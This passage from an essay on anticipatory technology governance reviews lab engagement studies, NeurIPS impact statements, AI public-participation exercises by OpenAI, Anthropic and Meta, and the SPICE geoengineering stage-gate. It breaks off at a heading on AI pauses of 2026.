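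Urueña replies that Nordmann's definition of anticipation covers only the predictive approach. Nordmann welcomed scenarios, as long as people treat them as proposals for a different arrangement of society. He also wanted ethicists to begin by examining promoters' visions, which Urueña considers a critical form of anticipation. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what "anticipation" means.

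Their disagreement is about practice as well as terminology, and the evidence on practice favours Nordmann. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* examines 17 published exercises that their organisers presented as responsible innovation, anticipatory governance or a related approach. Most only explored impacts. Five openly questioned the social purposes of the technology, but two of these took the technology itself for granted. Only one, on 3D printing, also examined the visions and promises. Even its organisers wrote no scenario in which 3D printing did not exist, so the participants could not easily consider a moratorium. Many organisers wrote the scenarios at their desks and then asked other people to comment. Most of the published accounts do not show any effect on later research. The sample is small and the review is not presented as exhaustive, but the people who ran these projects knew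 the theory.

Speculation is easier to defend when the stakes are high, because preparing for a bad enough outcome can be sensible even if it is unlikely. Urueña adds that people can also err by treating a future as too abstract, as many have done with climate change. Grunwald, a philosopher who studies technology assessment, accepts speculation as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it is. He denies that it counts as applied ethics, because applied ethics needs a real case to work on.

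Workshop participants still have to decide which futures are too implausible to discuss. Urueña cites Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink for the view that a statement is plausible when it makes sense to a particular audience. Engineers and nurses will therefore draw the line in different places. Participants will often learn more from asking who found a scenario plausible, and why, than from the scenario itself.

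### Social scientists in the laboratory

Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006), in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, proposed that social scientists and humanists join researchers in the laboratory, rather than take them away for a day or two of workshops. They compared research to a river, with officials and funders upstream deciding which research to support, and regulators and buyers downstream dealing with the results. Midstream, scientists make many small decisions about materials, methods and equipment. "Modulation" means adjusting these decisions in light of social concerns. Scientists already respond to such concerns, often without noticing. A visitor can help them notice, after which they may begin to adjust their work on purpose.

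Fisher tried this himself in an engineering laboratory that Mahajan directed at the University of Colorado. He then led the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project, the twenty laboratory studies that Guston reported from his Arizona centre. Each of the ten doctoral students worked in two laboratories for about twelve weeks apiece, so that the project could compare countries as well as fields. Daan Schuurbiers, for example, joined researchers in Delft in the Netherlands and at Arizona State University.

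The visitors met the scientists regularly and brought no code of ethics. They picked a decision that one of the scientists was facing and asked about four things: the opportunity or problem, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. Suppose a chemist needs a catalyst and mentions price and yield as considerations. When the visitor asks whether anything else matters, she remembers that one candidate is toxic and that somebody has to dispose of the waste. She may then try a safer catalyst that she would otherwise have passed over.

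The changes that followed were mostly small, such as a safer procedure or a different choice of material. In *What Happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) examined whether scientists would question the values behind their work as well as the best means of doing it, and reported that some did. So the method can prompt scientists to discuss the purpose of their research. But a funder has already paid for the project by the time the visitor arrives, so a scientist who comes to doubt its aim can do little except alter details or leave.

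There is fairly good evidence that regular questions of this kind make scientists think and sometimes act differently, since similar results came from different countries and fields. The evidence is weaker on how much this matters. The laboratories had agreed to take part, the host in Colorado had helped to develop the method, and the person who described a change was usually the one who had hoped for it. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether a new habit lasts. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2013) tried the approach with industrial biotechnologists, all of whom said afterwards that reflecting on social and ethical aspects was part of their job. That is encouraging for its use in companies, though it doesn't show that the biotechnologists acted on this view.

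### What NeurIPS asked its authors to write

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried a much less demanding exercise on a much larger scale. It told authors to include a broader impact statement in every paper for its 2020 meeting, covering the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The conference suggested saying who might benefit, who might be disadvantaged, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so.

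These are product questions. Nobody asked the authors why they had chosen the topic or what else they might have worked on.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) identified themes in a sample of 300 statements, including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements differed in how specific they were, how much uncertainty the authors admitted, and whether they recommended ways to reduce the harm. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers, nearly 1,900 of them, and compared them by region, type of institution and subject. They advised conferences to create better incentives, set clearer expectations and be more open about the process. Both teams studied texts, so they could not tell whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research. It probably seldom did, since most authors wrote theirs for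 a paper they had nearly finished.

In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. One item asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and they could answer yes, no or not applicable. The organisers still encouraged authors to write about such effects. The checklist made it easier to comply without much thought, although the conference could still reject papers on ethical grounds, as it had a few in 2020.

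Katzman and colleagues conclude from research on these exercises that computer scientists may name the harms of their work but rarely discuss or carry out measures against them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training and methods. Many computer scientists regard anticipation as impossible, or believe that bad outcomes will happen whatever they design. Those who try tend to treat the task as prediction, looking for probable harms from technical errors and overlooking social effects on people who never use the system.

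Partnership on AI brings together companies, universities and other groups. Its 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, similarly found that some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

Better methods would help researchers anticipate consequences. Users of Farsight, a tool built by Google researchers that suggests possible risks of generative AI applications, also asked for advice on reducing those risks. But training is not enough, because researchers gain little by admitting that their methods could do serious harm, and the admission gives sceptical reviewers a reason for concern. Partnership on AI recommended that research leaders review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones.

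The white paper also comes closer than the conference did to raising the question of purpose, because it encourages authors to report their motivation and the intended application. An author whose video manipulation technique could be used to make fake sexual images of people without their consent should state its intended use, such as digital effects in films. Partnership on AI wanted this information to weigh benefits against risks, and did not suggest that all research needs a socially useful application. Readers would learn why the author did the work, but she would not have to justify choosing it over other uses of her time.

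Katzman and colleagues would also give regulators a role. Laws often refer to "reasonably foreseeable" harm, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act does, without specifying what a developer should have foreseen. Under their proposal, an official investigating a harm would ask whether the team had planned properly, used suitable methods and acted on the results. If it had not, the developer would be liable. This would give companies a financial reason to do the work well, but it might also lead them to produce documents that only make the work look good. Katzman and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a standard for telling the difference.

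### Reflection before the money arrives

In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe a panel they set up at Stanford University to have researchers consider the consequences of their work earlier. The usual ethics boards in American universities protect the people who take part in a study, and under US federal rules, they are supposed to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A team could therefore build a surveillance tool from public data without any ethics board considering its effect on society.

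The panel works with programmes that award grants. Applicants write a statement describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world, and commit to measures against those risks. Academics from several disciplines comment on the statement and, where necessary, send it back for improvement. Researchers cannot receive the money until they have completed the process.

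Bernstein and colleagues evaluated one year of this with a large AI grant programme at the university. Every researcher who answered their survey was willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Only about two dozen people answered, so the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 37% to 77%. These were also self-reports, made to colleagues at the researchers' own university about a panel that might review them again. Even so, a majority reporting a change in design is a better result than anyone has shown for the NeurIPS statements. The review's timing probably explains much of this, since researchers can still change a project that is only a plan.

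The panel's comments concerned product and process: harms to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse people in the research plan, possible misuse, and the balance of the datasets. Applicants had to explain what could go wrong and what they would do about it. The grant programme decided whether the work deserved support, judging the proposals on merit. The panel's instructions did not require it to ask about purpose, though it could have done so with more effect than the visitors in STIR because the money had not yet been paid out.

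### Asking experts about the future of European AI policy

Anticipation can also cover the rules for a whole field. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study of AI governance in Europe. In a Delphi study, researchers send experts a questionnaire, then question them again based on the first answers. The participants are anonymous to one another so that nobody defers to a famous name. Most Delphi studies aim for consensus, but this one was a Policy Delphi, which looks for disagreements and the assumptions behind them.

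The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part: 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 answering both. Nearly all were policymakers, academics, or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Participants rated the probability and desirability of statements about the future, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and could explain their scores in writing. The second round covered policy options and their importance.

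Scoring desirability and probability separately revealed a gap between them. Of the experts, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Some 81% expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, which none of them wanted. New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions, such as citizen panels, also scored much higher for desirability than for probability. When the experts had to rank priorities, citizen participation came last, although several had praised it in their comments. Some experts said they found the ranking questions difficult, so the low ranking may partly reflect a badly designed question.

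Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the speed of AI development is a real barrier to democratic oversight. That goes a little beyond their data, which show that some experts believe it is a barrier. The belief itself may hinder oversight, because an official who is sure that citizen panels will never happen has little reason to propose one, which makes the panels less likely. Ojanen and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that talk of an AI race narrows the options that people take seriously.

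The panel's answers were more useful on how to keep regulation from going out of date. EU policymakers have relied on technology-neutral wording, which avoids tying a law to one technical design, and on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. The experts valued these less than money and staff for the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Most (84%) considered these resources important, and 80% rejected industry self-regulation as a basis for policy. A panel with more people from companies might have answered differently.

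The questionnaire covered risks, rules and institutions but included no question about what Europe wants AI for. The responses closest to this question were two open comments. In one, a respondent wrote that Europeans should stop running after others and ask what their societies need, which might sometimes involve AI but often would not. In the other, a respondent observed that a risk-based approach leaves out values that people cannot easily express as risks. Organisers who want such answers will probably have to ask for them directly.

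### An observatory for AI in nuclear energy

In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) propose finding out where, how and why people in the nuclear industry use AI. Engineers already apply it to reactor design, materials research and maintenance planning, and some researchers are working on reactors that would run with few operators or none. Staff and students also use chatbots to analyse data and write reports, but few organisations document this use.

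Verma and Williams think the industry should examine all this early because nuclear accidents often have old causes. At Fukushima, engineers fixed the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, decades before the 2011 tsunami. Bad decisions about AI could go unnoticed in the same way. Verma and Williams also worry about losing human skill. Removing people from a plant reduces human error, but it also removes operators' ability to improvise, which has kept some incidents from becoming accidents.

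Their plan follows a version of anticipatory governance with five parts, each of which has a practical task:

- Hindsight means learning from the history of nuclear regulation, in particular how companies gained influence over the officials who were supposed to control them.
- Insight means knowing what people use AI for, and their motives.
- Topsight means seeing how the technology interacts with connected systems, such as the power grid.
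- Prescience means noticing early signs of how AI could change the work itself.
- Engagement means finding out what members of the public hope and fear.

The observatory, modeled on one that Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed in 2018 for gene editing, would begin with an annual international survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students, followed by interviews. Its staff would publish the results online, track new regulations and hold workshops for AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public. Because companies may keep their most advanced uses secret, Verma and Williams suggest that a confidential board could review those uses and publish only summaries of the trends.

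Verma and Williams's questions go further than any the conference or the Stanford panel asked. They say that a vision of nuclear plants without human safety staff is almost certainly driving current developments, and they want people to examine that vision and consider others. It is doubtful that companies will answer candidly, since they need not reply to a survey about why they are automating a control room, and a public relations department can easily supply a reason. Verma and Williams would like every organisation in the sector to declare its uses of AI, but only regulators or employers could enforce this.

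The final workshops are meant to produce agreed norms for adopting AI, and that wording assumes that the industry will adopt it. A group that began by asking how a plant should be staffed could still conclude that some jobs should stay with people. As of the 2025 paper, the observatory was a plan and had no survey results on how the industry would respond.

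## Who is included, and what may they decide?

Verma and Williams would bring in members of the public only at the workshop stage. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) extend inclusion to the framing of an issue, so organisers who follow them have to invite people while the project can still change, including some whom the developers would not normally meet. The organisers also have to let participants object that the question is the wrong one.

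A consensus conference on gene therapy, held by Japanese researchers in the late 1990s, shows what outsiders can add. Ordinary citizens questioned specialists and wrote recommendations. One clinician showed them the consent document he gave patients for an experimental treatment, and said he was confident of its quality. The citizens thought patients would not understand it, and one noticed a line asking patients to leave their bodies to medicine if the therapy had "an unfortunate outcome". *Acting in an Uncertain World* (Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe, 2009) retells the story, along with a Japanese speaker's conclusion that the experts had the most to learn.

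### How to judge a forum

Callon and colleagues, three French scholars, argue that citizens in modern democracies delegate twice. They leave research to specialists and decisions to elected representatives. This works badly in disputes such as those over nuclear waste or mad cow disease, when the specialists are unsure and the people affected want a say. Citizens, experts and officials then end up arguing together in what the three scholars call hybrid forums. They propose three criteria for judging how well a procedure organises such a forum:

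- Intensity is partly a matter of how early lay people join the research. They have more influence if they help to formulate the problem than if scientists consult them about applying a finished result. It also depends on whether the groups merely state their positions or have to listen to one another and negotiate.
- Openness depends on how many different groups take part and how independent they are of established organisations. Participants should also be able to challenge anyone who claims to speak for them.
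- Quality depends on whether people can make their case properly and answer objections, and on whether the discussion continues for long enough to matter.

By these standards, opinion polls and referendums do not count as dialogue. A pollster assumes that people already have opinions, writes the questions and the possible answers, and interprets the totals without asking the respondents what they meant. Callon and colleagues note that governments and companies have used polls on biotechnology to find out which information would make people accept it.

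The three criteria concern the discussion itself, so a forum could do well on all of them and still have no effect. A critic also has to ask whether anyone with power will act on the result.

### The American forum of 2008

The best-documented attempt to include the public in anticipatory governance is the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which Guston's Arizona centre organised with North Carolina State University in March 2008. Participants discussed using nanotechnology, together with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, to enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) count 74 participants in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, while a brochure quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* gives 86.

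Universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California each hosted a panel. The procedure, adapted from Danish consensus conferences, took a month:

1. Each university advertised for volunteers in newspapers and online, then chose a panel that resembled the local community. The organisers excluded a few people with conflicts of interest and paid participants $500 at the end.
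2. Participants read a 61-page briefing, which a Danish expert on consensus conferences and the director of a nanotechnology project in Washington had reviewed for balance. It included fictional scenes, such as a brain chip that loads information during sleep and a system that tracks people through DNA in sewage.
3. Each panel met for a weekend to discuss the briefing and decide which issues to pursue.
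4. All six panels joined nine two-hour online sessions, in some of which they questioned experts on brain implants, medical regulation and ethics.
5. Each panel met for a second weekend and wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers did not try to produce a single national report.

All six panels were concerned about whether regulation would work, and all wanted more public information, including more events of this kind. Five wanted fair access to enhancements and wanted funders to put treating disease first. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, and three wanted to protect people's right to refuse an enhancement.

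The organisers had chosen human enhancement as the subject, but most of the panels answered a purpose question by saying that the money should go to treatment first.

Questionnaires before and after the forum show that people changed their minds in both directions. The share with no opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 55% to 3%, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28% and the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%. Almost everyone was hopeful both before and after, but support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. Of the five enhancements the organisers asked about, participants ended up supporting only an implant that catches diseases early.

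These results count against the suspicion that organisers use such events to promote a technology. Participants also do not seem to have gone along with their group out of politeness, since about 90% said afterwards that its report reflected their own preferences. But the organisers evaluated their own forum, and the volunteers were not typical of Americans. About 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25% of the country, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9%.

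By Callon and colleagues' criteria, the forum does best on how serious the discussion was. Participants had time, good information and access to experts, and their average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. The forum does less well on intensity. The panels met early, before most of the enhancements existed, but scientists only answered their questions and did not work with them on any research problem. The organisers also recruited individuals to resemble a population, and the panels' work ended after a month, whereas Callon and colleagues care more about groups that form around a problem and keep arguing about it.

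The National Citizens' Technology Forum had little visible effect on policy. The Danish Board of Technology, which runs the Danish conferences, helps communicate their results to parliament, but the American organisers had no such channel. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, points out that recruiters told volunteers the recommendations were for policymakers, although no policymaker had any formal duty to consider them. Guston arranged a briefing for the nanotechnology caucus in Congress in March 2009, and members of the Colorado panel wrote an open letter to their representatives. Participants left more confident that they could discuss such matters but less convinced that officials would listen.

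### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted far more people than the 2008 forum did, usually for less time each, and mostly about how a model should behave.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that applicants had to address questions from OpenAI's list. OpenAI said that other matters, including economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight, but it limited the grants to model behaviour.

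OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners worked on practical problems, such as how to recruit people with poor access to the internet and how to get one coherent result from people who disagree. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more when it combined AI with human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. Rappler also reports that 85% of the team's participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they had discussed.

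The grants paid for research on methods, so they did not oblige OpenAI to adopt any rule. Afterwards OpenAI said it was designing a process to collect outside input and use it to train its models. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Most of the respondents' views matched its published rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they did not. The survey therefore had a real effect on the rules, though it took OpenAI's own version as its starting point.

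Anthropic went further by using the public's answers to train a model. It normally trains Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge its own responses against a written list of principles, called the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which members of the public supplied the principles.

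A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but its data did not allow matching on race. The researchers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because answers in a trial without this filter had been poor. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded some people whom chatbots will affect.

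The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements. They saw 21 example statements from the researchers, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant.

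The researchers then had to choose among the statements. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

The result is the statement's "group-aware consensus", a number from 0 to 1. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores about 0.77. At 95% and 50%, it scores about 0.48, even if the first group is about twice the size of the second and nearly four in five participants agree overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that training would work without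 changes.

The researchers trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic training but calls the method a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this, because the larger of the two recognised groups cannot outvote the smaller. But a minority too small for the software to recognise as a group has no such protection. It is also unclear whether the model follows the list. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how far it did, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular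 principle.

Huang and colleagues let participants write their own proposals, which opinion polls usually don't allow. But the instructions told participants that they were writing rules for a chatbot, and the researchers removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Participants who thought that Anthropic should not build the chatbot would have had trouble expressing that view in a statement the researchers would keep.

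The company kept its own list for its products, with one known exception. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the experiment.

Meta has run the longest series of exercises. It started with a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, and Meta lists three later forums on AI:

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
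|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how generative AI deals with users |
| October 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | How AI agents should personalise their service and interact with users |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and where they see most value in them |

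Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designs and runs the forums with Meta, using deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers recruit a representative sample and ask its members for their views before and after they receive balanced material, discuss it and question experts. In Meta's version, people talk by video in groups of eight to ten while software manages the speaking turns.

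This partly answers the objection to polls, since participants hear other people's reasons before they answer. Still, the main result is a set of survey answers, and Meta decides what they mean for its products. Meta wants topics that are important, involve hard choices and affect more than one product. In 2025 it asked where users see the most value in AI agents, which leaves little room for participants to say they see no value in them.

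Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the company publishes the results of its community forums so that others can use them too. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), she argues that such openness makes products better and safer. Meta promises only that the findings will "inform" its decisions. Its example of a direct effect is an option to mute speech automatically in its virtual worlds, which followed a forum on bullying there. Democracy Technologies quotes a Meta representative as saying that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system.

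Governments can ask wider questions because they have no product to improve. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends to discuss what role AI should play in Europe. The discussion covered AI policy as a whole, but the citizens' role was only advisory.

The table compares the 2008 forum with what the companies did:

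| Exercise | Who set the question? | Could participants question building the system? | Who had to act on the result? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | The organisers chose the topic, and the panels chose the issues | Yes, and most put treating disease first | Nobody | A congressional briefing and an open letter, with no known change in policy |
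| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | OpenAI wrote a list, and teams chose from it | No, the grants covered behaviour | Nobody | New methods. OpenAI later changed some of its rules after a separate survey |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, though participants wrote statements | No, they wrote rules for a chatbot | The researchers, for one experimental model | That model, and one principle in Claude's constitution |
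| Meta's AI forums, 2023–25 | Meta, with Stanford | The guiding questions assumed that it would exist | Nobody | Meta says the findings inform its decisions |

The companies have a reasonable case for asking about behaviour. Many people have used a chatbot and can say what they disliked about it, and engineers can act on the answer. It is harder to judge whether a company should build a more capable model, since that depends on costs, rivals and forecasts. But the 2008 panels dealt with technologies that mostly did not exist, and after a month they gave sensible views on which ones deserved public money. That suggests the public could discuss purpose, given enough time and information, though it does not show that a company would let the answer affect its plans.

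### Inside the laboratories

In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London examined why AI companies include the public so rarely. They interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked in commercial AI laboratories, from start-ups to large companies, and three were outside experts on participation.

Most interviewees approved of involving the public, and several thought that companies had a duty to do it. Few could describe a project of their own. The method they mentioned most often was consultation with people outside the company, who were usually specialists. Groves and colleagues conclude that laboratories make little use of participation and give participants no power to decide anything. They found several obstacles:

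- Participation is slow and expensive, and its benefits are difficult to measure. One interviewee thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- Nobody clearly owns the work. It tends to depend on individuals or ethics teams, and one interviewee said that promoting it put you at odds with the rest of the company.
- Staff worry about exploiting people. Some feared "participation washing", in which a company consults the public to improve its image.
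- Companies gain little by publishing what they did, and might give away something that a competitor could use.
- With general-purpose systems, participants find it hard to imagine what they are discussing. One company gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI in general, and concluded that the exercise had lacked focus.

The last obstacle helps explain why companies prefer questions about how a chatbot should behave. Groves and colleagues found that product teams got clearer feedback because their participants had something specific to react to. A panel asked about an AI system's purpose could have the same advantage if the question were narrow enough, such as whether a hospital should replace its night receptionist with an AI agent.

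One interviewee from a large company said managers had told a project team to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same person recalled colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair.

A dozen interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is, and many of the people Groves and colleagues approached declined. But the bias in the sample probably favours the companies, because many interviewees had an interest in participation. If even they could name few projects, the rest of the industry was unlikely to be doing much more. The interviews ended before OpenAI announced its grants, and three leading companies have since published exercises with hundreds or thousands of participants, so the claim that companies have no reason to be open about participation now looks too strong. The finding about power has held up better,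 as the table shows.

### Does participation legitimise decisions already taken?

Many scholars of participation suspect that companies and governments consult the public to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Callon and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. Officials may let people talk until they have learned which objections to expect and then stop listening, or they may hold a consultation only so they can say they held one. Either way, they are "getting people to speak in order to silence them more effectively".

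Sincere organisers can have the same effect. Jasanoff did not accuse the organisers of the Japanese gene therapy conference of bad faith, but she told them it was "a parody of democracy", because no government had asked for it and it was therefore unlikely to lead to a political decision. Huang and colleagues tried hard to keep their own views out of the public constitution, and published their data so that others could check. But Anthropic could truthfully say it had trained a model on the public's principles, even though the public had never discussed whether it wanted the model. The more carefully a company consults people about smaller questions, the easier it becomes to forget that nobody asked them whether they wanted the technology at all.

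The usual reply is that even a flawed exercise can raise questions its organisers did not intend. In June 1998, a French parliamentary office held a citizens' conference on genetically modified crops. Callon et al. cite a colleague who thought that, despite its limits, the conference had temporarily opened up to public debate what had previously been hidden from it. The 2008 forum had no power, but its participants rejected most of the enhancements the organisers described, and the Colorado panel went on to lobby Congress. Participation can also change what people expect of themselves. According to Rappler, people who had discussed AI policy with the Collective Dialogues team became more likely to think that the public could help guide AI.

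This reply works best where participants can speak at length and in public, because then the organisers cannot control what they say. It is weaker for exercises that produce only votes and survey scores, which a company can report without mentioning the objections behind them. Defenders of the reply also tend to overlook a problem shown by the 2008 results. People who give up a month and hear nothing back may reasonably conclude that officials are not interested, and be harder to recruit next time.

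A sponsor could answer much of this criticism by stating beforehand which decision is still open and promising to respond publicly to the recommendations, including those it rejects. OpenAI, for example, could ask a panel whether it should build an automated AI researcher by 2028, and on what conditions, before it commits most of the money. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation, and two pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, which they said requires companies to involve patients when developing medical devices. Another interviewee warned that AI companies would look for ways around such a rule as soon as it existed.

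## Can the process change or stop a project?

The volunteers in the 2008 forum had no power to stop anyone from working on human enhancement. The 2013 framework by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten covers that power under responsiveness. For example, British research funders had already required a small geoengineering trial to pass a stage-gate, a review that a project must pass before its next stage can begin, and the trial never took place.

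### The SPICE balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a £1.6 million project that UK research councils agreed to fund in 2010. Its researchers wanted to know whether people could cool the planet as large volcanic eruptions do, by putting fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. One group studied which particles to use, another studied how to deliver them, and a third modelled the effects on the climate.

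The delivery group, based in Cambridge, was interested in a hose hanging from a giant tethered balloon. A working version would have to reach a height of about 20 km. The engineers first wanted to see how a balloon and its tether behave in the wind, so they planned to fly a small balloon 1 km above a disused airfield and spray out about 150 litres of water.

The water was harmless, but this would have been the first outdoor test in Britain of equipment for this kind of geoengineering, and the funders expected controversy. The lead funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), therefore made the balloon trial conditional on a stage-gate, while the rest of the project went ahead. An independent panel, chaired by Macnaghten, judged the plans against five criteria:

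1. Safety. The team has identified the main risks, can manage them, and has shown that they are acceptable.
2. Legality. The trial complies with the relevant regulations.
3. Communication. The team has a clear way of explaining the nature and purpose of the project, so that people can have a balanced discussion about it.
4. Future uses. The team has described where the research might lead and with what effects, and will review this as it learns more.
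5. Public views. The team has a way of finding out what the public and interested groups think of those uses and effects.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on safety and legality, where an ordinary risk assessor would have stopped, but it asked for more work on communication, future uses and public views.

The team expected to fly the balloon that October, but in late September the EPSRC postponed the trial for about six months to allow more consultation. At almost the same time, more than 50 non-governmental organisations sent a letter demanding that the government cancel it. They feared that a harmless test would make it easier to proceed to actual geoengineering. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* quoted the team's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, as calling the subject "controversial and potentially alarming" and promising openness.

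Social scientists also held workshops about the trial with members of the public. Almost all the participants would have let it go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere. The panel could do little about that discomfort because it had authority only over the balloon trial.

### Who stopped the trial?

In May 2012 the team cancelled the trial. Watson gave his reasons in a statement in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). He was speaking for himself, though he said all the project partners had agreed on the decision.

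One reason was that no international agreement covered such experiments. Watson thought that even a harmless model at one-twentieth scale was "somewhat premature". Many of his colleagues disagreed because existing aircraft could already inject sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so a hose would not make anything newly possible.

Another reason was a patent application on the delivery technology, filed before the team proposed SPICE. It named two members of the team, according to The Conversation. The funding bodies had learned of the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the grant, but Watson and many others heard the details only a year into the project. They had all agreed not to profit from its results. Nobody accused the patent holders of acting improperly, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, said that patents were normal in engineering and that any income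 would go to a trust fund for causes such as climate change. He said he would have been more worried if an oil company had applied first.

Watson also pointed out that proper consultation would take time. The rest of the project was meant to use the balloon data, so the trial lost value with every month of delay, and another postponement would effectively cancel it.

Hunt said more bluntly that the EPSRC had not given the go-ahead, that the team could not spend the council's money without it, and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, agreed that the project had never cleared the stage-gate and thought this was reason enough to postpone the trial.

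These accounts suggest that the panel and the council never rejected the trial, but stopped it by withholding permission until the team gave up. Without the stage-gate, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, before the team had settled its differences over rules and patents. But the five criteria did not include the two problems that Watson put first. The panel did not have to ask whether international rules existed or who might make money from the hose, although the funders already knew about the patent. People had time to argue about these matters because the existing criteria had delayed the trial.

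Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten do not present the case as a full test of their framework. The council had chosen and funded SPICE before it introduced the stage-gate, so the panel could rule on the balloon but not on whether the project should exist. The SPICE researchers, not the panel, made the final decision. The three scholars' restraint is more persuasive because one of them had chaired the panel.

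A panel that met before the grant could have asked whether Britain should study particle injection at all, and what else the councils could do with £1.6 million. By 2012 it was mostly too late to ask. Hunt said that almost all of SPICE was going ahead as normal, and the engineers flew kites to study the wind instead. A group of Oxford researchers had proposed starting earlier. According to REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study from Britain's official assessment of university research, they wanted a stage-gate at every step from concept through design and field trials to deployment. At each gate, researchers would have to show how they had addressed five principles, including treating geoengineering as a public good and involving the public in decisions.

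SPICE was also unusually easy to stop. A public body controlled the money, the lead scientist had his own doubts, and no company stood to lose customers. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra" to scientifically more important work. The case shows that an outside reviewer can delay research for reasons other than danger, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the project mattered a great deal to the people running it.

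### The AI pauses of 2026

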